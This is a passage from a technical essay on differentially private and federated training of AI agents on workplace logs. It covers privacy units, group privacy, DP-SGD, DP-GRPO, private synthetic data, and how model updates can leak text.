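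The manufacturer could combine the two approaches. Fixed rules would hold back every trace that touches pricing or legal disputes, and a model would flag doubtful cases among the rest for an employee to decide. But somebody would still have to define which uses of the traces are proper. Offices have familiar norms about who may see a salary or a draft contract, but hardly any about training a product that competitors will use. The manufacturer, its supplier and the clerk could each want a different standard, and building one of these into the model would override the others.

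## Differential privacy and the choice of what to protect

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can change the outcome of training, whatever the record contains. Unlike redaction and review, it therefore doesn't depend on recognising what is sensitive. The supplier's clerk would have some protection even if every detector had missed the clerk's name. The strength of that protection depends on what counts as one record, which isn't obvious for agent traces.

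### The definition

Call two datasets neighbours if one of them contains a single extra record and they are otherwise identical. Private training adds random noise, so the same data can lead to many different models, each with some probability. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

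Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ (delta). The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger protection.

Suppose a model trained without the invoice trace would have a 1-in-1,000 chance of correctly suggesting that the supplier had been in a payment dispute. At ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so training on the trace could raise that chance to at most 2.7 in 1,000, plus δ. At ε = 8, the factor is about 2,981, which puts the limit above 100%, so the guarantee would rule out nothing in this case.

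The same limit applies to membership inference. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung, 2026) explains that the share of training records a membership inference test correctly flags is at most e^ε times the share of outside records it flags by mistake, plus δ. At ε = 1, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate can catch at most about 2.7% of the training records. At ε = 8, the limit is useful only for tests with very low false-alarm rates. A test that wrongly flags one in 100,000 outside records could catch at most about 3% of the training records.

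Researchers have come to use larger values of ε. In *Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation* (2010), Dwork, Naor and colleagues called the choice a social question and had in mind values such as 0.01 or 0.1, and in some cases ln 3 (about 1.1). Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung use 8 and describe it as a common value in private fine-tuning of language models.

Trainers set the allowance δ well below one divided by the number of records, because a procedure that published each trace in full with probability δ, and did nothing else, would satisfy the definition. With 100,000 traces and a δ of 1 in 100,000, it would publish one complete trace on average.

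The guarantee limits how much the result of training with a record can differ from the result of training without it. According to Dwork and colleagues, people therefore risk little by taking part, because any outcome would have been almost as likely if they had stayed out. The guarantee does not hide facts that many records share. If the 5,000-euro approval limit is applied in 3,000 of the manufacturer's traces, a model can learn the limit with or without the invoice trace, and the guarantee still holds for each trace.

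Differential privacy also covers only what the trainer releases, so it does not protect against a break-in at the trainer. Anyone who obtained the random numbers used to generate the noise could undo the protection, so Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung assume that these numbers stay secret.

### Using the model and the data again

Once a model has this guarantee, nothing people do with it can weaken the guarantee unless they go back to the original data, a property researchers call post-processing. The guarantee holds however many questions customers ask, and even if a vendor trains the model further on unrelated material. If the models in the Enron experiment had learned the email addresses under differential privacy, the later training on harmless facts could still have raised the risk, but not past the limit set at the start.

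Training on the same data again uses more of the privacy budget. Under the basic rule of composition, the budgets of successive releases add up, so a vendor that retrains on the same traces every month at ε = 1 has used up to ε = 12 after a year. More careful accounting usually gives a lower total. Trial runs also count if the trainer uses them to choose settings, but published budgets often leave them out. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung state that their budget covers only the final run.

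The vendor could instead train each monthly update only on that month's new traces, so that each trace counts once. But the clerk sends invoices every month, and *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) points out that the budgets add up again for a fact that recurs across separate batches. The vendor could truthfully report ε = 1 for every trace while the clerk's protection weakened each month.

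### From one token to a whole organisation

The privacy unit is what the definition of differential privacy treats as one record. For data that arrives over time, Dwork and colleagues introduced the basic choice between event-level and user-level privacy. Event-level privacy hides one action, such as a single visit to a website where people check their flu symptoms. That is enough if each person visits about once. People use search engines repeatedly, so the aim there is user-level privacy, which hides a person's entire history. The table applies these and three other units to the invoice example.

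| Privacy unit | What it hides | Who remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| One token or step | A single word, message or tool call | The clerk, because the bank details appear in both the email and the payment order |
| A window of steps | A few consecutive steps | Anyone whose details reappear later in the trace |
| A trace | The whole invoice task | The employee and the clerk, who appear in other traces |
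| A person | All traces of the employee who used the agent | The clerk, unless the trainer also counts the traces as the clerk's |
| An organisation | All of the manufacturer's traces, including the approval rule | The supplier, if its other customers contribute traces too |

A low privacy budget guarantees little when the unit it protects is very small. *Protecting User Prompts via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (Batan Arachchige, Asghar and colleagues, 2026) scrambles each character of a prompt separately before the user sends it to an outside model. If each character has a budget of ε, a word of n characters has a budget of nε. A German account number has 22 characters, so ε = 1 per character becomes 22 for the whole number. That guarantee allows a given output to be up to e^22, or about 3.6 billion, times more likely under one account number than another. The method still hid rare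 names fairly well in tests, but mostly because rare words are hard to guess, not because of the formal guarantee.

*Differentially Private Event Sequences over Infinite Streams*, by Kellaris, Papadopoulos and colleagues, proposed w-event privacy, which protects details that lie close together by covering everything that happens within any window of w consecutive moments. In the paper's example, hiding one of a commuter's locations does little if the locations before and after it reveal the route. With w = 1 this is event-level privacy, and as w grows to cover the whole stream it approaches user-level privacy.

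In the invoice trace, the supplier's email is the third step and the payment order is the seventh. Both contain the bank details, so a window of three steps could hide only one copy, and hiding both would take a window of five. The window would need six steps to include the employee's correction, which also reveals that the supplier replaced an invoice. Related steps can be much further apart in longer traces, so no short window is safe.

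Windows fit a series of monthly updates better. Under Kellaris and colleagues' scheme, the budgets within any window must add up to no more than ε. A vendor that wants ε = 1 over any three months can use a budget of 1/3 each month. An isolated dispute that lasted six weeks would then be well protected. The clerk's dealings over a full year would have a total budget of 4, and that total would grow with each further update. Hiding everything about a person in an endless stream would take unlimited noise, so a vendor that updates its model indefinitely can't promise that at any fixed budget.

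The whole trace is a natural unit to protect because a trainer often gets that protection by default. *Privacy Evaluation of Generative Models for Trajectory Generation* (2026) sets out a similar range of units for records of people's movements. It reports that protecting one complete trajectory is the most common choice in deep learning, since the standard algorithm protects one training example. A trainer can lose even this protection by accident. If the trainer cuts a long trace into four training examples, each becomes a separate record, and the privacy budget for the whole trace is four times as large.

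Reinforcement learning raises the same problem, because a task attempted eight times would have eight times the privacy budget if each attempt counted as a separate record. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung avoid this by treating a task and all attempts at it as one record. They add that this protects individual prompts rather than people.

Protecting each trace separately protects people unevenly, because some people appear in far more traces than others. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, counted 240,173 training records from the Enron emails. The median sender had 2 records, the average was 13.2, and one sender had 5,049. Agent logs are probably as lopsided, with most of the traces in an accounts department coming from the few employees who process invoices all day.

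*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide to private synthetic data, recommends protecting at least whole users where possible. It warns that larger units, such as everyone in an organisation, make the guarantee much harder to achieve. But for a model trained on traces from a pool of companies, the organisation is the only unit in the table that protects the approval rule, because the rule appears throughout the manufacturer's traces. With that protection, the model can't depend heavily on anything that only one company knows. Protecting the whole organisation makes no sense for a model that the manufacturer trains only on its own traces, since the neighbouring dataset would be empty and a strong guarantee would require the model to learn almost nothing.

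### What a guarantee per trace is worth to a person

Group privacy converts a guarantee for one record into a guarantee for several. Take a person with k traces, and remove these from the dataset one at a time. Let P₀ be the probability of some result with all k traces included, P₁ the probability after one removal, and so on down to P_k, when none remain. The definition gives

P₀ ≤ e^ε P₁ + δ

Applying it again to P₁ gives

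P₀ ≤ e^ε (e^ε P₂ + δ) + δ = e^(2ε) P₂ + (1 + e^ε) δ

After k steps, the result is

P₀ ≤ e^(kε) P_k + δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

The privacy budget for a person with k traces is k times the budget for one trace. An employee with 200 traces and ε = 1 per trace has a budget of 200. Including that employee's data could then change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e^200, or about 7 × 10^86. This limit would allow a result to go from practically impossible to certain, so it gives the employee no meaningful protection. To give the same person ε = 2, the trainer would need ε = 0.01 per trace.

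The allowance δ grows faster than k. With 200 traces at ε = 0.01, the last term of the formula multiplies δ by about 636. A δ of one in a million per trace becomes roughly 1 in 1,570 for the person. To give the person a δ of one in a million, the trainer would need a per-trace δ of about 1.6 in a billion. At ε = 1 per trace, the multiplier is so large that no practical δ would be small enough.

With a budget of 200, the formal guarantee no longer rules out the model revealing the employee's secrets, though real leakage is often well below the formal limit. Chua and colleagues also note that tighter group formulas exist for the usual training algorithm. Still, a frequent user of the agent can learn almost nothing about their own risk from a vendor's claim of ε = 1 per trace.

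Two common methods protect people more evenly. The first caps the number of traces per person. With a cap of 10, a budget of 2 per person allows 0.2 per trace, but the trainer must discard 190 traces from the employee who has 200. The second combines a person's contributions at each training step and limits their total influence, so the budget no longer depends on how many traces the person has. Both methods require the trainer to know whose trace each one is.

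### Secrets that many records share

Suppose fifty of the manufacturer's employees have traces that name the same client, and the trainer gives each employee a privacy budget of 2. Removing any one employee's traces still leaves the client in the traces of the other 49. Group privacy across all fifty gives the client a budget of 100, which is too large to offer meaningful protection. The client may also have the most to lose from a leak, for example if the traces discuss its late payments.

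An access token can spread in the same way. If one token appears in the logs of all eight members of a team, a budget of 2 per person becomes 16 for the token. The repeated tokens in the logs of Khan and Kumar K S suggest this is realistic. A budget for the whole organisation would cover the token, provided the token never left the company.

Suppose the supplier also uses an agent and joins the same pool. Both companies' logs now contain the email thread about the replaced invoice. With a budget of 2 per organisation, the thread has a budget of 4, because hiding it means removing two organisations. The factor rises from about 7 to 55, and δ grows about eightfold. This weaker guarantee still sets a real limit for rare events. If the supplier had sent a notice of new bank details to fifteen customers in the pool, the budget for that notice would be at least 30, and the guarantee would again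 be meaningless.

Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* that cases like these are normal, because people use language to tell each other things. Differential privacy needs records with clear boundaries. It protects privacy well when each person's secret stays inside that person's record, as in a medical table, but secrets in ordinary writing have no such boundaries.

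The paper gives the example of Alice, who tells her friend Bob about her divorce. Removing Alice's messages from a dataset would leave Bob's reply, in which he asks about custody of the children. Removing the entire conversation wouldn't be enough either, because Bob also tells Charlie about the divorce. Sometimes the person concerned hasn't written any of the messages. In the Enron emails, an employee sent his wife's social security number to a colleague to arrange insurance. She didn't work there, so removing messages she wrote would leave her number in the dataset.

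Group privacy weakens as more people share a secret, but Brown and colleagues argue that widely shared information is often no less sensitive. Hundreds of employees may know the number of a company credit card. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about shell companies, in secret for a year before publication. The ideal guarantee would hide each secret wherever it appears. To define that guarantee, however, somebody would have to say where each secret begins and ends, and differential privacy was attractive because it avoids such judgements.

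They conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people intended for the public, except perhaps when further training a user's own model on that user's private data. On this view, the manufacturer could use its logs to adapt an agent for itself but should not contribute them to a shared pool.

Brown and colleagues accept that the formal guarantee holds however the records are linked, and that training with it is better for a user than training without it. They object that people will mistake a limit on one record's influence for a promise to protect their secrets.

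Agent traces strengthen the objection in one respect. An agent that searches the accounts mailbox can retrieve the same email in every later task involving that supplier, so a message sent once can end up in dozens of traces. But workplace data is easier to protect than data from private life, because many business secrets stay inside one company. A guarantee for the whole organisation can protect the company credit card even though a guarantee for each employee cannot, and the approval rule is similar. The objection has most force for clients, suppliers and private individuals, because their information constantly crosses company boundaries.

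### Larger units, deduplication and removing known secrets

A more precise unit can deal with part of the problem. *It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) lets one record belong to several people, such as the sender and all recipients of an email. Two datasets count as neighbours if they differ only in the content of the records that belong to one person. Replacing the text of every email that person had sent or received would then leave the trained model almost the same. In the invoice example, the trace could belong to both the employee and the clerk.

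Their guarantee treats the list of people linked to each record as fixed, so it protects the content of the clerk's emails but does not formally hide that the clerk was involved. A stronger version would also hide the clerk's involvement, but Ganesh and colleagues consider the existing algorithms for it far too slow for training language models.

Shared ownership also makes it harder to cap contributions. In their small example, four people exchange five emails, and Bob is a party to four of them. If nobody may appear more than twice, the trainer can keep at most three emails. Finding the largest permitted set in a big collection is computationally hard, so they use a simple procedure that adds a record only if nobody would exceed the cap, which tends to favour records with few people. With a cap of 10, a client who appears in 600 traces would force the trainer to drop 590 of them, including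 some that other people's limits would have allowed. The agent would then have much less training data on the company's most important account.

The method also needs a reliable list of the people in each record. Email headers list senders and recipients, but not a colleague whose sick leave comes up in the text. Brown and colleagues anticipated this difficulty, pointing out that treating a whole conversation as one person's data doesn't cover what others say elsewhere. The trainer could search the text for names, but then the guarantee would depend on the detectors that differential privacy was supposed to make less important. If the detector missed a client in half of the traces, the method would not apply its cap to that client in those traces.

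Deduplication reduces the number of records that share a secret (k in the group formula). It should work well for emails that an agent has retrieved many times, because the copies are identical. It does little for Alice's divorce or the Panama Papers, where people refer to the same facts in different words. As with redaction, deleting an email but keeping the payment order that copied from it could backfire.

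Deduplication can affect the privacy guarantee. Suppose the trainer keeps only one copy of each repeated email. If somebody withdraws the trace that holds that copy, a copy from another trace takes its place. Withdrawing one trace then changes two records, and the trainer has to account for that in the privacy budget.

Removing known secrets before training is the best way to protect credentials and account numbers. Brown and colleagues, who are sceptical of redaction in general, accept that it helps with well-defined secrets whose meaning doesn't depend on context. The manufacturer has a list of the tokens it issued and can search every log for those exact strings. Revoking the tokens also makes the one the eight colleagues share harmless, whatever the privacy budget. The manufacturer can search for a client's name and account number in the same way, but not for a description of the client's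 financial troubles.

Removal and differential privacy complement each other because they tend to fail on different things. A detector may overlook an unusual surname that appears in one trace, but differential privacy protects that kind of rare detail. Differential privacy gives little protection to a credential that appears in hundreds of traces, but the copies are easy to find and remove once one has been identified. Neither method protects a fact that many people describe in their own words. If forty employees at three companies discuss a supplier's plan to close a factory, no search string will find all the references, and withdrawing any one person's or company's traces would still leave the plan in the others. The trainer could protect it only by discarding every trace that mentions it, and someone would first have to recognise those traces.

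## What differentially private training costs

To guarantee differential privacy, a trainer has to limit how far each record can change the model and then add noise to every change. Both steps reduce what the model can learn from the records. The loss is small when there are very many short records. It is harder to keep small with pooled agent traces, because the traces are long and the pool may contain only a few companies.

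### The training algorithm

The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which uses gradients, as ordinary training does. A record's gradient has one number for each trained weight, which measures how the loss on that record would change if the weight changed slightly. The gradient's norm, or length, is the square root of the sum of the squares of these numbers. A record whose gradient has a large norm would change the model a lot.

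Given n records, Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung divide each training step into four parts:

1. Sample. The program picks each record with probability q, independently of the others, so a step uses about qn records.
2. Clip. It computes the gradient g of each picked record and shortens any gradient whose norm exceeds a limit C: clipped g = g × min(1, C / ‖g‖).
3. Add noise. It sums the clipped gradients, adds a list z of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σC, and divides by the expected number of records: ĝ = (sum of clipped gradients + z) / (qn).
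4. Update. It changes the weights θ in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version, θ_new = θ − ηĝ, where η is the learning rate.

The number σ is called the noise multiplier. If the invoice trace has a gradient with norm 5C, the program divides it by five. Including the trace then changes the sum by at most C, and the noise is large enough to obscure a change of that size. The privacy budget ε is calculated from σ, q, the number of steps and δ. C doesn't affect it, because the noise scales with C. Sampling also protects the trace, because most steps leave it out and an outsider can't tell which ones.

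### Ten thousand traces or twenty companies

The noise contains one random number for every trained weight, so with p weights its norm is about σC√p, where σ is the noise multiplier and C is the clipping norm. This norm doesn't depend on how many records the step uses. With σ = 1 and a million trained weights, it is about 1,000C.

Suppose the trainer protects each trace separately and uses 10,000 traces in a step. Each clipped gradient has a norm of at most C, so their sum can reach 10,000C, ten times the noise of 1,000C. If the trainer instead protects whole companies and has 20 in the pool, the program must combine each company's traces into one gradient before clipping it. A company with 50,000 traces can then contribute no more than one with 50, and the sum is at most 20C, a fiftieth of the noise.

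A small pool also loses the privacy benefit of sampling. In one run, Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung used a noise multiplier of about 1 for 50 steps and picked each record with a probability of 1.8% per step, which gave ε = 1. A trainer with only 20 companies would want all of them in every step. The same multiplier and number of steps would then give an ε of about 54 by the standard formula for Gaussian noise. Bringing it back to 1 would take about 26 times as much noise.

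This makes a guarantee for whole organisations look impractical for a pool of 20 companies, though only that guarantee protects the manufacturer's approval rule. The trainer could add companies, but would need thousands rather than dozens to come near the first case. The trainer could also train fewer weights. With a noise multiplier of 1, training only 400 weights reduces the noise to 20C. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method. The trainer does a short private training run, finds the main directions in which the weights moved, and then trains and adds noise only along those directions. The paper reports that public or related data can also supply the directions, with no loss of privacy. It is doubtful that a few hundred directions are enough to teach an agent a new kind of task.

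Norms are only a rough guide to what a model will learn, and they can make learning look easier or harder than it is. The figure of 10,000C holds only if every trace pushes the weights the same way, and real gradients partly cancel. But the noise is spread over a million directions and is only about C in any one of them. If all 20 companies' gradients agreed, their combined 20C would stand out clearly. A consistent signal also grows faster than the noise over many steps, because random noise partly cancels. The remaining noise in the other directions can still damage abilities the model already had.

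### DP-GRPO: reinforcement learning on private problems

Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung showed in October 2026 that a model can learn even when the noise is much larger than the signal. Their method, DP-GRPO, applies DP-SGD to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model makes eight attempts at each problem, and DP-GRPO combines them into one gradient and clips it once, so that the problem and all its attempts are protected as one record. It also compares each attempt only with the other attempts at the same problem, because otherwise one problem could alter another's gradient before clipping.

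The team trained a model with 1.5 billion weights using low-rank adaptation, a common technique that trains small added matrices, which here held about 4.6 million weights. For the MATH benchmark, they trained for 50 steps, using about 128 of the 6,988 training problems in each step, and set ε to 8. The noise was about eight times as large as the largest possible signal. For GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, they used similar settings and 100 steps.

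Any private training run might change a model's score somewhat, so the researchers also trained a control with the same attempts, checks, clipping and noise, but the program ignored the rewards. DP-GRPO scored 2.65 percentage points higher than the control on MATH and 3.24 points higher on GSM8K. The control stayed within 0.4 points of the untrained model, so the gain came from the rewards. Part of the gain on MATH came from putting answers in a marked box, which the scorer required. When the researchers also accepted correct answers outside the box, the advantage over the control fell to 1.34 points. GSM8K's scorer did not require a box.

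DP-GRPO's gain over the untrained model was 85% of the gain from non-private training on MATH (2.51 points against 2.96) and 90% on GSM8K (3.60 against 4.02). These percentages are rough because each non-private figure comes from a single run with different settings. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, DP-GRPO's gain was only 45% of the non-private gain (4.71 points against 10.52).

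The researchers think the difference reflects how much there was to learn. Noise makes each training step less effective, which matters little when the model can improve by only three or four points. If that is right, the maths results are a poor guide to workplace agents. A company considering sharing its traces presumably expects them to improve an agent by more than three points, and the CommonsenseQA result suggests that private training would then reduce performance more.

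Stronger protection lowered accuracy on MATH surprisingly little. Adding enough noise for ε = 1 reduced it by 0.57 points, and the researchers put the drop at no more than 1.2 points. They didn't repeat this test on CommonsenseQA, where a larger drop seems more likely.

Private supervised fine-tuning with the same budget did no better than the untrained model on the maths problems, where models imitated worked solutions. On CommonsenseQA, where the text to imitate was a four-token statement of the answer, it gained 4.95 points, about as much as DP-GRPO. Fine-tuning probably failed on the maths problems because clipping applies to the whole solution. A worked solution is mostly intermediate steps, so the final answer accounts for only a small part of the clipped gradient.

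### From short problems to long traces

Private fine-tuning has worked fairly well on short texts for years. *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Yu, Naik and colleagues, 2021) trained a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It reached 87.8% accuracy at ε = 6.7, compared with 90.2% without differential privacy. Larger models lost less accuracy than smaller ones. Later work has narrowed the gap with better ways of setting the clipping limit and the noise, but mostly on short records. For example, *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues, 2025) used hospital records of about 400 tokens each.

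Agent traces are more than a hundred times as long as DP-GRPO's answers on MATH, which averaged 554 tokens. The coding traces in *TrajLong* average 82,590 tokens and its search traces 65,910. In *IdeaTrail* (2026), a collection of 1,170 traces in which agents develop research ideas, 98.5% exceed 64,000 tokens.

The clipping limit C is the same for a trace of 80,000 tokens as for an answer of 500. A loss mask reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In *TrajLong*, the mask left 22.51% of the coding tokens and 9.82% of the search tokens in the training target, or about 18,600 and 6,500 tokens per trace. An employee's correction might concern 20 of them. The CommonsenseQA result suggests training only on the corrected action. For the invoice trace, the target would be the payment order for 3,900 euros, and the model would read everything before it as context. Nobody seems to have tried this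 with private training on agent traces.

A trainer could also cut traces into short pieces and protect each piece. This creates many more records, which raises the signal relative to the noise, but the guarantee is much weaker. Google made this choice for VaultGemma, a model with one billion weights trained with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports a guarantee of ε = 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google packed several short documents into one sequence and split long ones across several. It could also use a document up to seven times, and each repeated sequence counted as a separate record.

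An average *TrajLong* coding trace would fill 81 sequences of 1,024 tokens each. If each sequence is protected at ε = 2, the simple rule for groups of records multiplies that by 81, giving ε = 162 for the whole trace. Tighter formulas would give a lower number, but the trace would still have far less protection than ε = 2 suggests.

Differentially private training also needs very large batches. VaultGemma used about 518,000 sequences in each of its 100,000 training steps. With a noise multiplier of 0.614 and a billion weights, the noise had a norm of about 19,000C, where C is the limit on each sequence's gradient norm. The signal's norm could be at most 518,000C. The team shortened the sequences partly to make such large batches feasible. A batch with the same number of whole coding traces would contain about 43 billion tokens, four times as many as *TrajLong*'s entire coding collection.

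Even with these batches, the model was much weaker than a comparable one trained without differential privacy. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11.24% and the similar-sized Gemma 3 scored 39.75%. On an easier set of science questions, they scored 51.78% and 71.34%. The VaultGemma paper compares its results to those of ordinary models from about five years earlier. But a memorization test, which gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked the next 50, found no memorized text in VaultGemma and some in every earlier Gemma model.

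A vendor could limit these drawbacks by starting with a capable public model and using differentially private training only on the traces. The privacy guarantee would cover only the traces, so any personal details the public model had already memorized would stay in it.

### Protecting each person

Training with a guarantee for each person reduces model quality more than protecting single records does. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on the Enron emails and treated all emails from one sender as the unit to protect. They measured perplexity, which is lower for better models. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. With up to ten emails per sender, perplexity was 19.5 without privacy, 28.5 at ε = 8 and 35.2 at ε = 1. The loss was large even though the data came from roughly 18,000 senders, far more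 than most companies employ.

For summaries of books, with each book as the unit of privacy, perplexity rose only from 25.6 to 27.0 at ε = 8, so the loss in quality depends strongly on the data. The number of records per person also matters. For the emails, five per sender worked better than two or ten at ε = 1, while ten worked best at ε = 8, because each extra email adds information but also requires more noise.

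A trainer can sample people instead of choosing a fixed set of records. At each step the program picks some people and, for each one, averages the gradients from a few of their records and clips the average. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) compared this with sampling individual records. Sampling people worked significantly better when the guarantee had to be strong or plenty of computing power was available. It also did better when each person's records were varied, as an employee's traces would be if the agent handled several kinds of work.

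Neither method solves the problem of having few users. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) warns that protecting each user can greatly reduce performance when the training data comes from few users. If each company counts as a user, a pool of 20 companies has far fewer users than any dataset in these studies.

### Whether rare failures survive

The privacy guarantee limits how much a model can learn from rare events. Suppose an agent trained without any examples of a certain failure would handle it correctly once in 1,000 attempts. If k traces contain the failure and each trace has a budget of ε = 1, the agent's chance of handling it correctly is at most e^k in 1,000, plus a small allowance for δ. Since e^6 is about 403 and e^7 about 1,097, the agent needs at least seven such traces to reach a success rate of one half. If the budget of 1 applies to each organisation instead,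 at least seven organisations must contribute examples. A better algorithm can't raise this limit, because it follows from the definition of differential privacy.

At ε = 8 per trace, the same formula would allow an agent to learn from a single example, but in practice the noise usually prevents this. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested how often a fact must appear before a model learns it. They trained the small model GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, in 15 passes over the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass. At ε = 13 and below, the model learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all.

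These thresholds probably overstate the difficulty for a large pool. Each pass contained only 580 statements, so the noise was large relative to everything the model could learn. But the team found a similar pattern in a more realistic experiment. They fine-tuned a model with 6 billion weights on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI topics that were mostly new to it. The source articles supported 32.9% of the model's claims about those topics before fine-tuning, 37.7% after fine-tuning without privacy, and 31.6% after fine-tuning at ε = 8. Private training therefore apparently taught the model nothing reliable about these topics.

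The private models also produced false statements about things they had failed to learn, often repeating the same ones. An invoice agent trained this way might confidently give a wrong approval limit, which would be worse than giving none.

Clipping may add to the problem. The model is likely to predict a trace of an unusual failure poorly, which tends to produce a large gradient, and clipping shrinks large gradients the most. Traces of routine payments would then keep more of their influence on training than traces of the failures a developer most wants the model to learn from.

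These results fit DP-GRPO's success if we distinguish new facts from existing abilities. DP-GRPO encouraged answers the model could already sometimes produce, whereas Ramesh and colleagues tested facts it had never seen. An agent can probably already compare two invoices and only needs to do so more consistently. Hundreds of traces from different suppliers could reinforce that habit, even if no two share names or amounts. A pricing formula that only one company uses is more like a fictional capital, and private training would tend to lose it. Differential privacy therefore works best for lessons that many traces share, which developers can often get from other sources.

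### Private synthetic data

A trainer can use private training to produce a new dataset instead of training the agent privately. The trainer first uses DP-SGD to fine-tune a generator, a language model that writes examples like the originals. The generator then produces as many synthetic records as needed, and the trainer trains the agent on them in the ordinary way. The trainer can inspect the synthetic records, remove bad ones and reuse the rest for any number of models without using more of the privacy budget.

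The trainer can also use private synthetic examples to choose settings, which avoids spending privacy budget on trials with the real data. In *DP-SelFT*, Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated such examples to choose which layers of a model to train. At ε = 5, this raised one small model's average accuracy on four language tests from 64.99% to 67.34%.

The generator has the same limits as any other privately trained model, so it will rarely write about a failure that occurred in only a few traces. Synthetic problems are also difficult to use for reinforcement learning because, as Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung point out, they come without verified answers. A generator could produce two conflicting invoices, but someone would still have to establish which one the agent should pay.

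*SYNAPSE* (Chakraborty and Gupta, 2026) is the closest attempt to use this method for tool-using agents. An agent with thousands of tools can't read the documentation for all of them, so it first searches for a few that seem relevant. Examples of past requests make that search more accurate, but the requests may be confidential. In *SYNAPSE*, several organisations jointly train a private generator on their requests and publish noisy counts of how often people used each tool. The generator then writes synthetic requests for each tool, with more for frequently used tools.

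Chakraborty and Gupta simulated five organisations with 4,306 requests and a catalogue of 2,159 tools. At ε = 4, the top five search results included a correct tool for 57.4% of test requests, compared with 32.5% when the search used only documentation. Indexing the original requests gave 58.9%, so privacy lowered the success rate by only 1.5 percentage points here. These figures cover tools that appeared in the original requests. Using only the noisy counts gave 53.1%, which suggests that much of the improvement came from knowing which tools were popular. The improvement was smaller with different search software, and only 3 to 4 points on a second catalogue.

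The success rate for tools that nobody had used in the original data fell from 46.9% to 44.3%, because popular tools moved above them in the results. A tool with few requests can also fall below the threshold for receiving any synthetic examples. In the paper's illustration, a group of clinics gets plenty of examples for looking up lab results but perhaps none for a rarely used allergy registry.

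*SYNAPSE* doesn't yet show that organisations can safely share real experience. Language models wrote all the requests, and the simulation drew its noise from public random numbers, so anyone could subtract the noise from the published counts. The intended guarantee covers single requests, not people or organisations. Most importantly, the generator writes only requests, not the agent's actions, the tools' responses or a user's corrections.

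No one appears to have published whole tool-use traces from a privately trained generator. Such a generator would have to keep names, amounts and tool responses consistent over tens of thousands of tokens, despite having learned from noisy gradients. Its output would also have to be better than synthetic traces made without private data. *Unlocking Implicit Experience* (2026) uses a model to turn ordinary text into tool-use traces, then fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter agent model on 10,000 of them. A second model removes traces with invented or inconsistent details, and this filtering consistently improved the results. A private generator would probably need such a filter even more, because privately trained models often make things up.

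Private distillation does not require generating complete records in advance. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung mention DP-OPD, a form of on-policy distillation that keeps the teacher fixed and trains the student with DP-SGD. The choice of teacher would be critical for workplace traces, because if a vendor had trained the teacher on the manufacturer's traces without differential privacy, adding noise to the student's training would not give those traces the advertised guarantee. A public teacher avoids this problem but would not have learned how the manufacturer handles replaced invoices.

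## Training across companies without moving the traces

Most of the methods so far need a trainer who collects everybody's traces. In federated learning, each company keeps its own traces. The manufacturer would never hand over the supplier's email, but the model updates or other material it sends out could still reveal what the email said.

### One round of federated averaging

The standard method is federated averaging. A coordinator sends the current model to every company, and each company trains its copy on its own traces. It then subtracts the old weights from the new ones and returns the difference, called its update. The coordinator combines the updates with a formula that Yang and colleagues give in their survey, *Federated Agent Optimization*:

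θ_new = θ + Σ (n_k / n) × Δ_k

Here θ is the old weights, Δ_k is the update from company k, n_k is that company's number of traces, and n is the total number of traces. The next round starts from θ_new.

Suppose the manufacturer has 5,000 traces, a wholesaler 3,000 and a logistics firm 2,000. Training raises one weight by 0.04 at the manufacturer, lowers it by 0.02 at the wholesaler and raises it by 0.01 at the logistics firm. The coordinator multiplies each change by that company's share of the traces and adds the results, so the weight in the shared model changes by 0.5 × 0.04 − 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.016. It does the same for every trained weight. To send less data, companies often freeze the main model and train only small added parts, called adapters.

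Engineers first used this method on phones, for example to improve the words a keyboard suggests. A coordinator may choose from millions of phones in each round. Each phone holds little data and may drop out at any moment. A pool of 20 companies is easier to run because the same members take part in every round, have reliable servers and are bound by a contract.

Privacy is harder to protect in the small pool. The manufacturer supplied half of the average above, whereas one phone barely affects an average of thousands. The members also know who else belongs, so they can often guess which company a leaked detail came from. A differential privacy guarantee for each participant is feasible with millions of phones, but with 20 companies it would need an impractical amount of noise.

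### How an update can reveal text

Take a layer of a model that multiplies its input x, the list of numbers standing for one token, by a weight matrix W. For a single token, the gradient of the loss L is

∂L/∂W = e xᵀ

where e lists the errors at the layer's output. Each row of this matrix is x multiplied by some number. Anyone who sees the gradient can therefore recover x up to its scale and look up the matching token. With more text, the gradient is a sum of such products and its rows are mixtures of the inputs. An attacker can still go through the vocabulary and test which tokens could be part of the mixture.

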